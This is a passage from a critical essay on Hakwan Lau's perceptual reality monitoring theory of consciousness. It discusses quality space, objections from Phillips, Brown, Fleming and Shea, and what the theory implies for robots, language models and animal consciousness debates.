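Lau compares this to a dictionary. Someone who hears that one word is on page 5 of the *Oxford English Dictionary* and another on page 505 can guess that they begin with different letters. In the same way, he says, the brain gets its quality space "for free", though he adds that the arrangement first had to evolve. A visual system need not have such a space. In the abstract of a talk, *The Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, Lau contrasts mammals with mantis shrimps, whose visual system appears to treat colours as separate categories, each detected or not, so nothing in the code makes red closer to purple than to green.

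The dictionary comparison also shows that, for Lau's argument to work, the discriminator must have addresses and respond to the order behind them. Page numbers are informative because the editors put the words in order and the reader knows the alphabet. An ordinary computer pointer is not informative in this way, since items at neighbouring addresses may have nothing in common. Lau argues that the prefrontal cortex must have some implicit grasp of the layout, because it sends signals back to particular sensory neurons when a person pays attention or exercises control. But an unordered list of addresses would be enough for it to reach the right neurons.

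Michel makes the connection differently. One of the discriminator's cues, how far a signal stands out from noise, measures how discriminable a feature is. If discriminability determines how things look, then tracking it amounts to tracking how things look to the perceiver. This avoids the dictionary, but it conflates two kinds of discrimination. A red signal's strength relative to noise indicates whether red is present, not whether red is easier to confuse with orange or with green, and the quality question depends on that comparison.

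If Lau's version works, it also explains why experience is hard to put into words. As Phillips and Brown describe it, the higher-order system has a pointer to a sensory signal rather than a detailed description of the experience that a person could read out. The signal's graded format doesn't translate easily into language, so people asked what red is like resort to comparisons, such as "a bit like orange". This is one of the more attractive parts of the account because it explains a familiar fact that Lau didn't build into the theory.

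### Smell and thought

The address argument fits smell less well than vision, because the brain's smell areas lack a neat spatial layout. Lau replies that these areas are "functionally spatially analog". He asks readers to imagine physically rearranging the neurons in a mammal's visual system while keeping every connection the same. The circuit would perform the same computations, so the physical layout can't matter.

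Phillips and Brown doubt that this is enough, and they have a point. Any circuit would survive that kind of scrambling, even one with no useful order. Lau needs evidence that similar smells activate overlapping groups of neurons, or groups with similar connections, and that the discriminator can use this. Fleming and Shea treat it as generally accepted that smells have a quality space, so he may well find such overlap. But the pointers would then have to follow connections instead of locations, and Phillips and Brown note that such pointers might have a looser relation to quality space.

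Conscious thought is harder to fit into this account, because it is unclear how anyone would map what thinking feels like. Researchers can use people's judgements to build similarity maps for emotions, faces and the meanings of thoughts. But as Fleming and Shea say, it is a further question whether those judgements reflect how the experiences feel. Someone may judge algebra more similar to geometry than to gardening just by knowing what the words mean.

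### Does the rest of the map matter?

Fleming and Shea also distinguish two versions of quality space theory, and the distinction poses a problem for Lau. In the modest version, a person experiences only relations between things they are actually experiencing, such as the contrast between a red patch and the green one next to it. The possible colours form a system, like the possible readings on a thermometer, but a single reading doesn't represent the others. In the stronger version, the whole quality space affects what each point in it feels like, much as the blue dot on a phone's map shows where the user is in relation to everything else on the screen.

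Lau's one-colour creature commits him to the stronger version. Fleming and Shea cite the book as an example of this version, which they then argue is hard to reconcile with PRM. They say that in PRM, experienced similarity comes from similarity between the discriminator's addresses, not directly from similarity between sensory signals. The addresses would therefore have to reproduce the structure of the whole map for the whole map to affect an experience. A leaner higher-order theory avoids this requirement because its higher-order mechanism can make a sensory signal conscious without reproducing any of the signal's structure. The signal keeps its position in the sensory network, which supplies the map.

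Fleming and Shea's main example of a leaner theory is Fleming's own rival model, which also fits the experiment with imagined stripes, so he isn't a neutral judge. Lau could answer that an ordered address already depends on the whole map, as a page number depends on the rest of the dictionary. But this again raises the question of how the discriminator uses the order. There is also evidence that prefrontal codes stretch or compress a feature depending on whether it matters for the current task. If the prefrontal map determined how colours look, we might expect their apparent similarity to change with the task. Fleming and Shea note some evidence that similarity judgements do shift with attention and task, so this objection isn't decisive.

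They propose several tests:

- **Change the map but keep the point.** Researchers would alter the wider sensory network, then use light to switch on the same neurons as before. If the whole map matters, the experience should change even though the local activity is identical.
- **Disturb the prefrontal cortex.** If experienced similarity depends on addresses there, magnetic stimulation or damage should alter how similar people judge things to be.
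- **Separate the two codes.** If researchers could change similarities between sensory signals without changing the higher-order ones, PRM predicts that behaviour might change while the feel of the experience stayed the same.

The first and third are mostly beyond current methods in humans, and animals can't describe what they see. Song and colleagues came closest to the first with a training procedure intended to strengthen the connections between two points in the visual field. The perceived distance between other, untrained locations changed as well. That is suggestive, but the training may also have changed the activity at those locations. If so, the experiment doesn't show that the rest of the map matters in its own right.

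### The grid-code test

In the Brain Inspired interview, Lau described another test, based on Stephen Fleming's suggestion to him that the brain might represent quality space with the same kind of code it uses for physical space. Rodents and humans have grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around and help it track its position. Similar codes seem to represent more abstract spaces. Bao and colleagues had people navigate a "space" of smells, whose two dimensions were the amounts of two odours in a mixture, and found grid-like activity in the prefrontal cortex.

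A prefrontal grid code would give Lau what the address argument lacks, a prefrontal map that preserves the order of sensory contents. But he said the code would have to appear whenever someone has a conscious experience, such as simply seeing a colour, because people can learn to treat almost anything as a two-dimensional space if a task requires it. He called the idea a long shot and said in 2022 that his group was already testing it. Two years later, Fleming and Shea still described the relation between grid codes and conscious experience as undetermined, and gave the same warning about learned tasks. The smell experiment therefore shows that the prefrontal cortex can map a sensory space, but not that it does so whenever someone smells something.

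### A being with the mechanism and no experience

Phillips and Brown say that even if all these tests turned out well for Lau, it would still seem easy to conceive of a "zombie", a being with a PRM mechanism and no experience at all. Adding quality space doesn't help much, because the zombie would also judge red to be more like orange than green. It would have trouble describing red too, since its higher-order system would have the same pointers to the same graded signals. Everything Lau explains about people would be equally true of the zombie, as one would expect from Chalmers's list of easy problems.

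A functionalist can reply that the zombie only seems possible, as water without hydrogen might to people who don't know any chemistry. If experience just is the right kind of processing, a being that had the processing would have the experience. But a global theorist can say the same, so the reply gives no reason to prefer PRM. Quality space doesn't give one either. Michel says PRM is compatible with other theories of why experiences feel as they do, and the local theorist Rafael Malach has his own version of quality space, in which the map lies in the connections between neighbouring sensory neurons and needs no discriminator. To support his claim to do better than his rivals on the hard problem, Lau therefore has to show that the prefrontal addresses contribute something to the feel of an experience that Malach's sensory map leaves out.

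## What the book implies about machines and animals

A theory of the mechanism behind conscious perception has implications for anything that might contain that mechanism, whether or not the theory solves the hard problem. Lau combines PRM with functionalism. Phillips and Brown quote his view that "information processing is all that matters", which he calls "the very premise of cognitive neuroscience". A discriminator made of silicon would therefore do as well as one made of neurons. Lau is also reluctant to attribute consciousness too widely, and he counts it against a theory if it implies that almost everything is conscious.

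On Lau's theory, most robots are not conscious because they have no discriminator, but an engineer could build a fairly simple robot that was. Many animals may also lack a discriminator, and Lau is cautiously sceptical that they are conscious. The theory therefore allows that a small robot with colour sensors could be conscious while a goldfish is not, although most people would sooner credit the goldfish with experience.

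### Simple programs and a conscious car

Lau complains that global theories imply "that very simple computer programs and robots may be conscious". For example, a program could have five small modules that read a thermometer, store the readings, compare them, run a fan and print messages. The modules compete to write to a shared slot that holds one item at a time, and all of them can read it, so a temperature written there is available to the whole system. A global theorist who thinks this program has no experience must add a requirement, such as a minimum number of modules or a capacity for planning, and explain why consciousness depends on it. Lau makes a similar complaint about local theories, which he thinks risk leading to panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere, even in electrons.

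Five years before the book, Lau had put his name to a friendlier treatment of global availability. He wrote *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (2017) with Stanislas Dehaene, the leading advocate of global workspace theory, and Sid Kouider. They argued that the word "consciousness" covers two kinds of computation:

- **C1, global availability.** The system selects a piece of information and makes it available for memory, action and report.
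- **C2, self-monitoring.** The system keeps track of its own processing, for example by estimating how likely it is to be right or by distinguishing what it perceives from what it imagines.

They labelled everything else C0, or unconscious processing, and put most of what neural networks could then do in that category, because human brains recognise faces and extract the meaning of words without awareness. C1 (availability) and C2 (monitoring) can occur separately. Typists show monitoring without availability when they slow down after a mistake they haven't noticed. When someone recalls a false memory and misjudges how reliable it is, the memory is available but poorly monitored.

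Their example of a machine without either is a car whose fuel light comes on while its other modules carry on as before, so it drives past petrol stations that may be marked on its own map. With C1, the modules would share the information and work together on the problem. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in his 2026 draft *AI and Consciousness*, reads the paper as arguing that self-driving cars could be conscious after a few straightforward changes.

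On that reading, the paper recommends the kind of result that Lau treats as an embarrassment in the book. The paper and the book are compatible only if C1 and C2 are functions that people call consciousness and neither is the same as subjective experience. By 2022 Lau no longer thought experience required C1. PRM keeps only one part of C2, the ability to tell perception from imagination.

### The robot with noisy colour sensors

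Lau's candidate for a conscious machine is a robot. Michel describes a version of it in detail, with colour sensors that sometimes respond to noise and a discriminator that passes pointers to a general, rational system for forming beliefs.

| What happens inside the robot | What it believes or reports |
|---|---|
| The discriminator accepts a signal from a red surface. | There is something red in front of it. |
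| The discriminator accepts noise from the red sensor, and someone tells the robot that nothing red is there. | It knows nothing red is there, but still has the urge to believe there is. |
| An engineer blinds the discriminator to red signals. | It forms no perceptual belief about red, although the sensor still responds. |
| Red and blue produce such similar signals that the discriminator uses the same address for both. | It knows people call the surfaces "red" and "blue", but they are the same to it. |

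The robot that can't get rid of a false red resembles a person looking at an illusion. The one with the blinded discriminator resembles a blindsight patient, at least as Lau understands blindsight. The robot that confuses red with blue links the thought experiment to quality space, because it answers questions about colour from how its own sensors respond, not from the physical similarity of the surfaces. It could also judge whether yellow is more like pink or more like blue. Michel thinks this goes some way towards giving the robot a subjective perspective. He concludes only that such a robot is as good a guess as any about what a conscious artificial system would look like.

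Lau accepts that some readers won't believe that a robot like this has experiences, but he asks, "What more plausible alternatives do we have?" He lists an inactive set of logic gates, a piece of brain tissue in a dish and a simple network capable of global broadcast. These are unflattering versions of what integrated information theory, local theories and global theories, respectively, might accept as conscious, and the robot does look like the best candidate next to them.

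But someone who thinks consciousness began with simple animals could answer "a honeybee", and the robot could do better on every item on Lau's list and still have no experience. The challenge is also in tension with his complaint about simple programs, because the robot's program might be quite simple too. Lau can reply that he never objected to simplicity itself. The program that runs the fan has no urge to believe something it knows to be false, and no way of judging which colours are alike. The two machines therefore differ in what they do, but whether they also differ in experience depends on whether PRM is true. This means the robot isn't evidence for PRM, though it can illustrate the theory.

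### Does a conscious system have to be alive?

Some researchers would deny that Lau's robot is conscious, however its program worked. They include the biological theorists whom Phillips and Brown think Lau overlooks. These theorists believe that science is far from a complete theory of the mind and should start by tracing how simple forms of consciousness evolved. On this view, an insect might well be conscious while Lau's robot is not.

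Lau's answer is functionalism, which he calls the premise of cognitive neuroscience, but that doesn't show that it is true. A scientist can study how the brain processes information without assuming that nothing else about the brain matters to the mind, just as a meteorologist can simulate a storm without assuming that the simulation is a storm. Phillips and Brown say only that the mind's independence from its material is "not obvious", which seems fair.

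A functionalist could accept much of the biological view. If consciousness depends on regulating a body, as several of these theories suggest, an engineer can describe that regulation as a function and build it into a machine. A robot that had to keep its battery charged and its motors cool might then qualify as conscious, and Lau's robot would be missing a component rather than made of the wrong material. The same approach might answer the Brain Science Podcast host's objection about the body and the emotions. Only the stronger claim, that living tissue itself is necessary, contradicts functionalism.

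### From the robot to a checklist

In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues published *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, a long report on how to assess AI systems. The authors included three of Lau's collaborators, Michel, Fleming and Megan Peters. They adopted functionalism as a working assumption, went through several scientific theories and drew up a list of 14 "indicator properties". A system with more of these properties is a better candidate for consciousness. Four of them come from higher-order theories, PRM in particular, and correspond closely to the parts of Lau's robot:

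- perception that is noisy, or that the system can generate from the top down;
- monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise;
- a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, with a strong disposition to believe what the monitoring supports;
- sparse and smooth coding that produces a quality space.

The report concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one with the indicators. Lau had said much the same about robots.

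Such a list is meant to assess how a system works instead of what it says. A language model trained on human writing can produce the sentence "they're just the same to me" without having sensors, let alone a discriminator. The robot's sentence is informative because of what causes it. In The Transmitter's *Babies, bees and bots*, the philosopher Tim Bayne notes that intelligent language is one of the most trustworthy signs of consciousness in humans, yet few people are inclined to treat the output of ChatGPT or Claude as evidence that these systems are conscious.

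Later work by members of the group has been cautious about language models. In 2025 many of the same authors, joined by Bayne and Chalmers, presented the indicators as a way to adjust one's estimate of how likely a system is to be conscious, not as a pass-or-fail test. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who had worked on the 2023 report, expects millions of users to mistake mimicry and role-play for human-like consciousness. But in *AI Consciousness* (2025), whose subtitle, "A Centrist Manifesto", is also the title of Lau's sixth chapter, he also argues that AI might achieve a profoundly alien form of consciousness, and that current theory is too immature to give a confident answer either way. Schwitzgebel, another author of the 2023 report, argues in the post *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* (2026) that it does not.

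PRM would at least make the question about language models more specific. Researchers would have to find out whether a model has a mechanism that separates signals reflecting the world from signals the model generated itself, and whether the model's beliefs depend on that distinction. If PRM is false, though, finding such a mechanism would be an interesting discovery about engineering but not evidence that the model is conscious.

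### Which animals might have a discriminator

Lau's scepticism about animals has limits. On the Brain Inspired podcast, he said "smart animals" presumably share the mechanism with very young children, but he didn't say how smart an animal has to be to have it.

The 2017 paper contains some of the better evidence for including monkeys. Dehaene and colleagues report that non-human primates have visual illusions and attention limits similar to those of humans, and that some animals will skip a test when unsure of the answer. In monkeys, prefrontal neurons also distinguish between seeing something and holding it in memory. This finding is the closest to what PRM requires, although neurons that distinguish the two cases don't have to be part of a mechanism that makes one of them conscious.

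Phillips and Brown ask how animals without a prefrontal cortex cope with sensory noise, since their senses are presumably as noisy as ours. If they filter out noise in some other way, that mechanism might also produce consciousness, and it becomes unclear why humans need PRM. A functionalist can't dismiss the other mechanism just because of where it is in the brain. A bird or an octopus could have a discriminator somewhere else.

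Lau might answer that filtering noise isn't enough. An eye that ignores all activity below a fixed level removes noise without representing anything as real or unreal, and an animal that never imagines or remembers scenes may need nothing more. Fleming and Michel's evolutionary account, which connects the discriminator with planning, supports this answer. But researchers would then need to investigate whether an animal can imagine, and the lack of a prefrontal cortex would be weak evidence by itself. Lau would also have to explain why his robot does enough to count as conscious, since its discriminator only has to separate colour signals from noise.

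### The argument over the New York Declaration

In April 2024 more than 280 researchers signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, and the number later rose to 480. They said there was "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in other mammals and in birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. They added that it would be irresponsible to ignore such a possibility in decisions that affect an animal.

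In *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress*, Lau (2024) objected that the signatories had defined consciousness as subjective experience but relied on evidence about flexible behaviour, such as learning, memory and problem-solving. He argued that such behaviour can occur without subjective experience. Blindsight patients can avoid obstacles and learn to react to threats in their blind field, and decapitated insects and even plants show some signs of learning. He did not conclude that birds and mammals have no experiences, and said he would like to believe that they probably do.

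Birch, who helped write the declaration, told Lau that experience and flexible behaviour are different concepts but may turn out to be the same thing in practice, or at least closely related. This reply is reasonable, because blindsight, if Lau is right about it, shows that some useful behaviour can occur without experience, but not that everything a crow or a rat does could. Lau also complained that none of the evidence "unequivocally" points to experience, which is a higher standard than a realistic possibility requires. His objection is stronger against the claim about "strong scientific support", particularly for birds.

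Lau also worried about the declaration's consequences. He thought reports that experts had declared insects conscious could encourage misinformed activism, noted that statements about fish sentience had reportedly made research harder to fund, and feared that serious people would stop taking the field seriously. He also disliked that the declaration had drawn attention through the media instead of peer review, although he had signed a much-publicised open letter the year before. Andrews, Birch and Sebo have continued to defend the research. Their *Evaluating animal consciousness* (2025) describes an emerging field that studies animal feelings scientifically.

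### The ethical impasse

Lau extended the argument to AI, fetuses and laboratory-grown brain tissue in *The Ethical Impasse of Current Consciousness Science* (*Neuron*, 26 May 2026), written with Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel, Jun Seo Hwang and Joseph LeDoux. In 2024, Lau had cited LeDoux's doubts about consciousness in rodents. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Can Neuroscience Measure True AI Consciousness?*, most strong claims about these cases rest on "markers" that track a general capacity for information processing, not subjective experience itself.

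The reasoning extends the book's argument about task-performance capacity to animals and machines. If a supposed sign of consciousness in people reflects good information processing, finding something similar in an animal or a machine doesn't show that it has experiences. AlphaGalileo's *Can AI Really Be Conscious?*, the press release for the paper, says that the authors want researchers to make more use of cases where awareness seems to separate from perception, such as blindsight and hemispatial neglect, in which patients fail to notice things on one side. They are not trying to settle whether any animal or machine is conscious. They also warn that poorly supported claims about consciousness helped to provoke behaviourism, the movement that drove the subject out of psychology for decades.

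Bayne's essay in The Transmitter defends the use of markers of consciousness. His example is the brain's response to a sound that breaks a pattern. People repeatedly hear three identical tones followed by a different one, and then hear four identical tones. The last tone is surprising only to someone who has kept track of the pattern. In adults, the brain's response to this kind of surprise appears to require consciousness. Researchers have also found the response in newborns, and perhaps in fetuses after 35 weeks. Lau's group could object that conscious adults are also better than unconscious ones at keeping track of patterns, so the response may be a sign of that ability rather than of consciousness.

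Bayne compares markers to a detective's clues, not proof, and says that finding this response in an AI system would be little or no evidence that the system is conscious. He proposes that researchers use theories to decide where each marker can be trusted, then use the markers to improve the theories. This could work if some of the evidence avoids the confound. But if the same flawed comparisons support both the theories and the markers, the two could agree and both be wrong.

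*Integrating neural organoids and AI* (2026) reports that neuroscientists commonly consider consciousness in organoids, small clumps of lab-grown neural tissue, highly improbable at present. It adds that researchers generally regard larger, more mature tissue removed from animal or human brains as unconscious. PRM also implies that any tissue without a discriminator and a system for forming beliefs is unconscious. But the *Neuron* paper gives no grounds for certainty about any of these cases, even for people who rely on PRM.

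The same restriction applies to the book. Some of PRM's support comes from people judging faint or masked stimuli, so the theory isn't secure enough to establish that a robot is conscious or that a fish isn't. The paper also emphasizes blindsight, so its argument is affected by the dispute over whether blindsight patients really see nothing. The press release says that such cases "suggest" experience and processing may be separable, while Neuroscience News wrongly says they prove it.

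Lau demands that a theory not attribute consciousness too widely, and he rejects theories partly because they would make simple programs conscious. But no experiment has shown that simple programs aren't conscious. Mazor (2026) warns in *Consciousness science as a marketplace of rationalizations* that claims about experience in other beings are often untestable, so the field risks producing theories that just endorse existing social practices. If the methods are as limited as Lau and his co-authors now say, his judgement about simple programs is an intuition too, and it gives little reason to prefer one theory over another.
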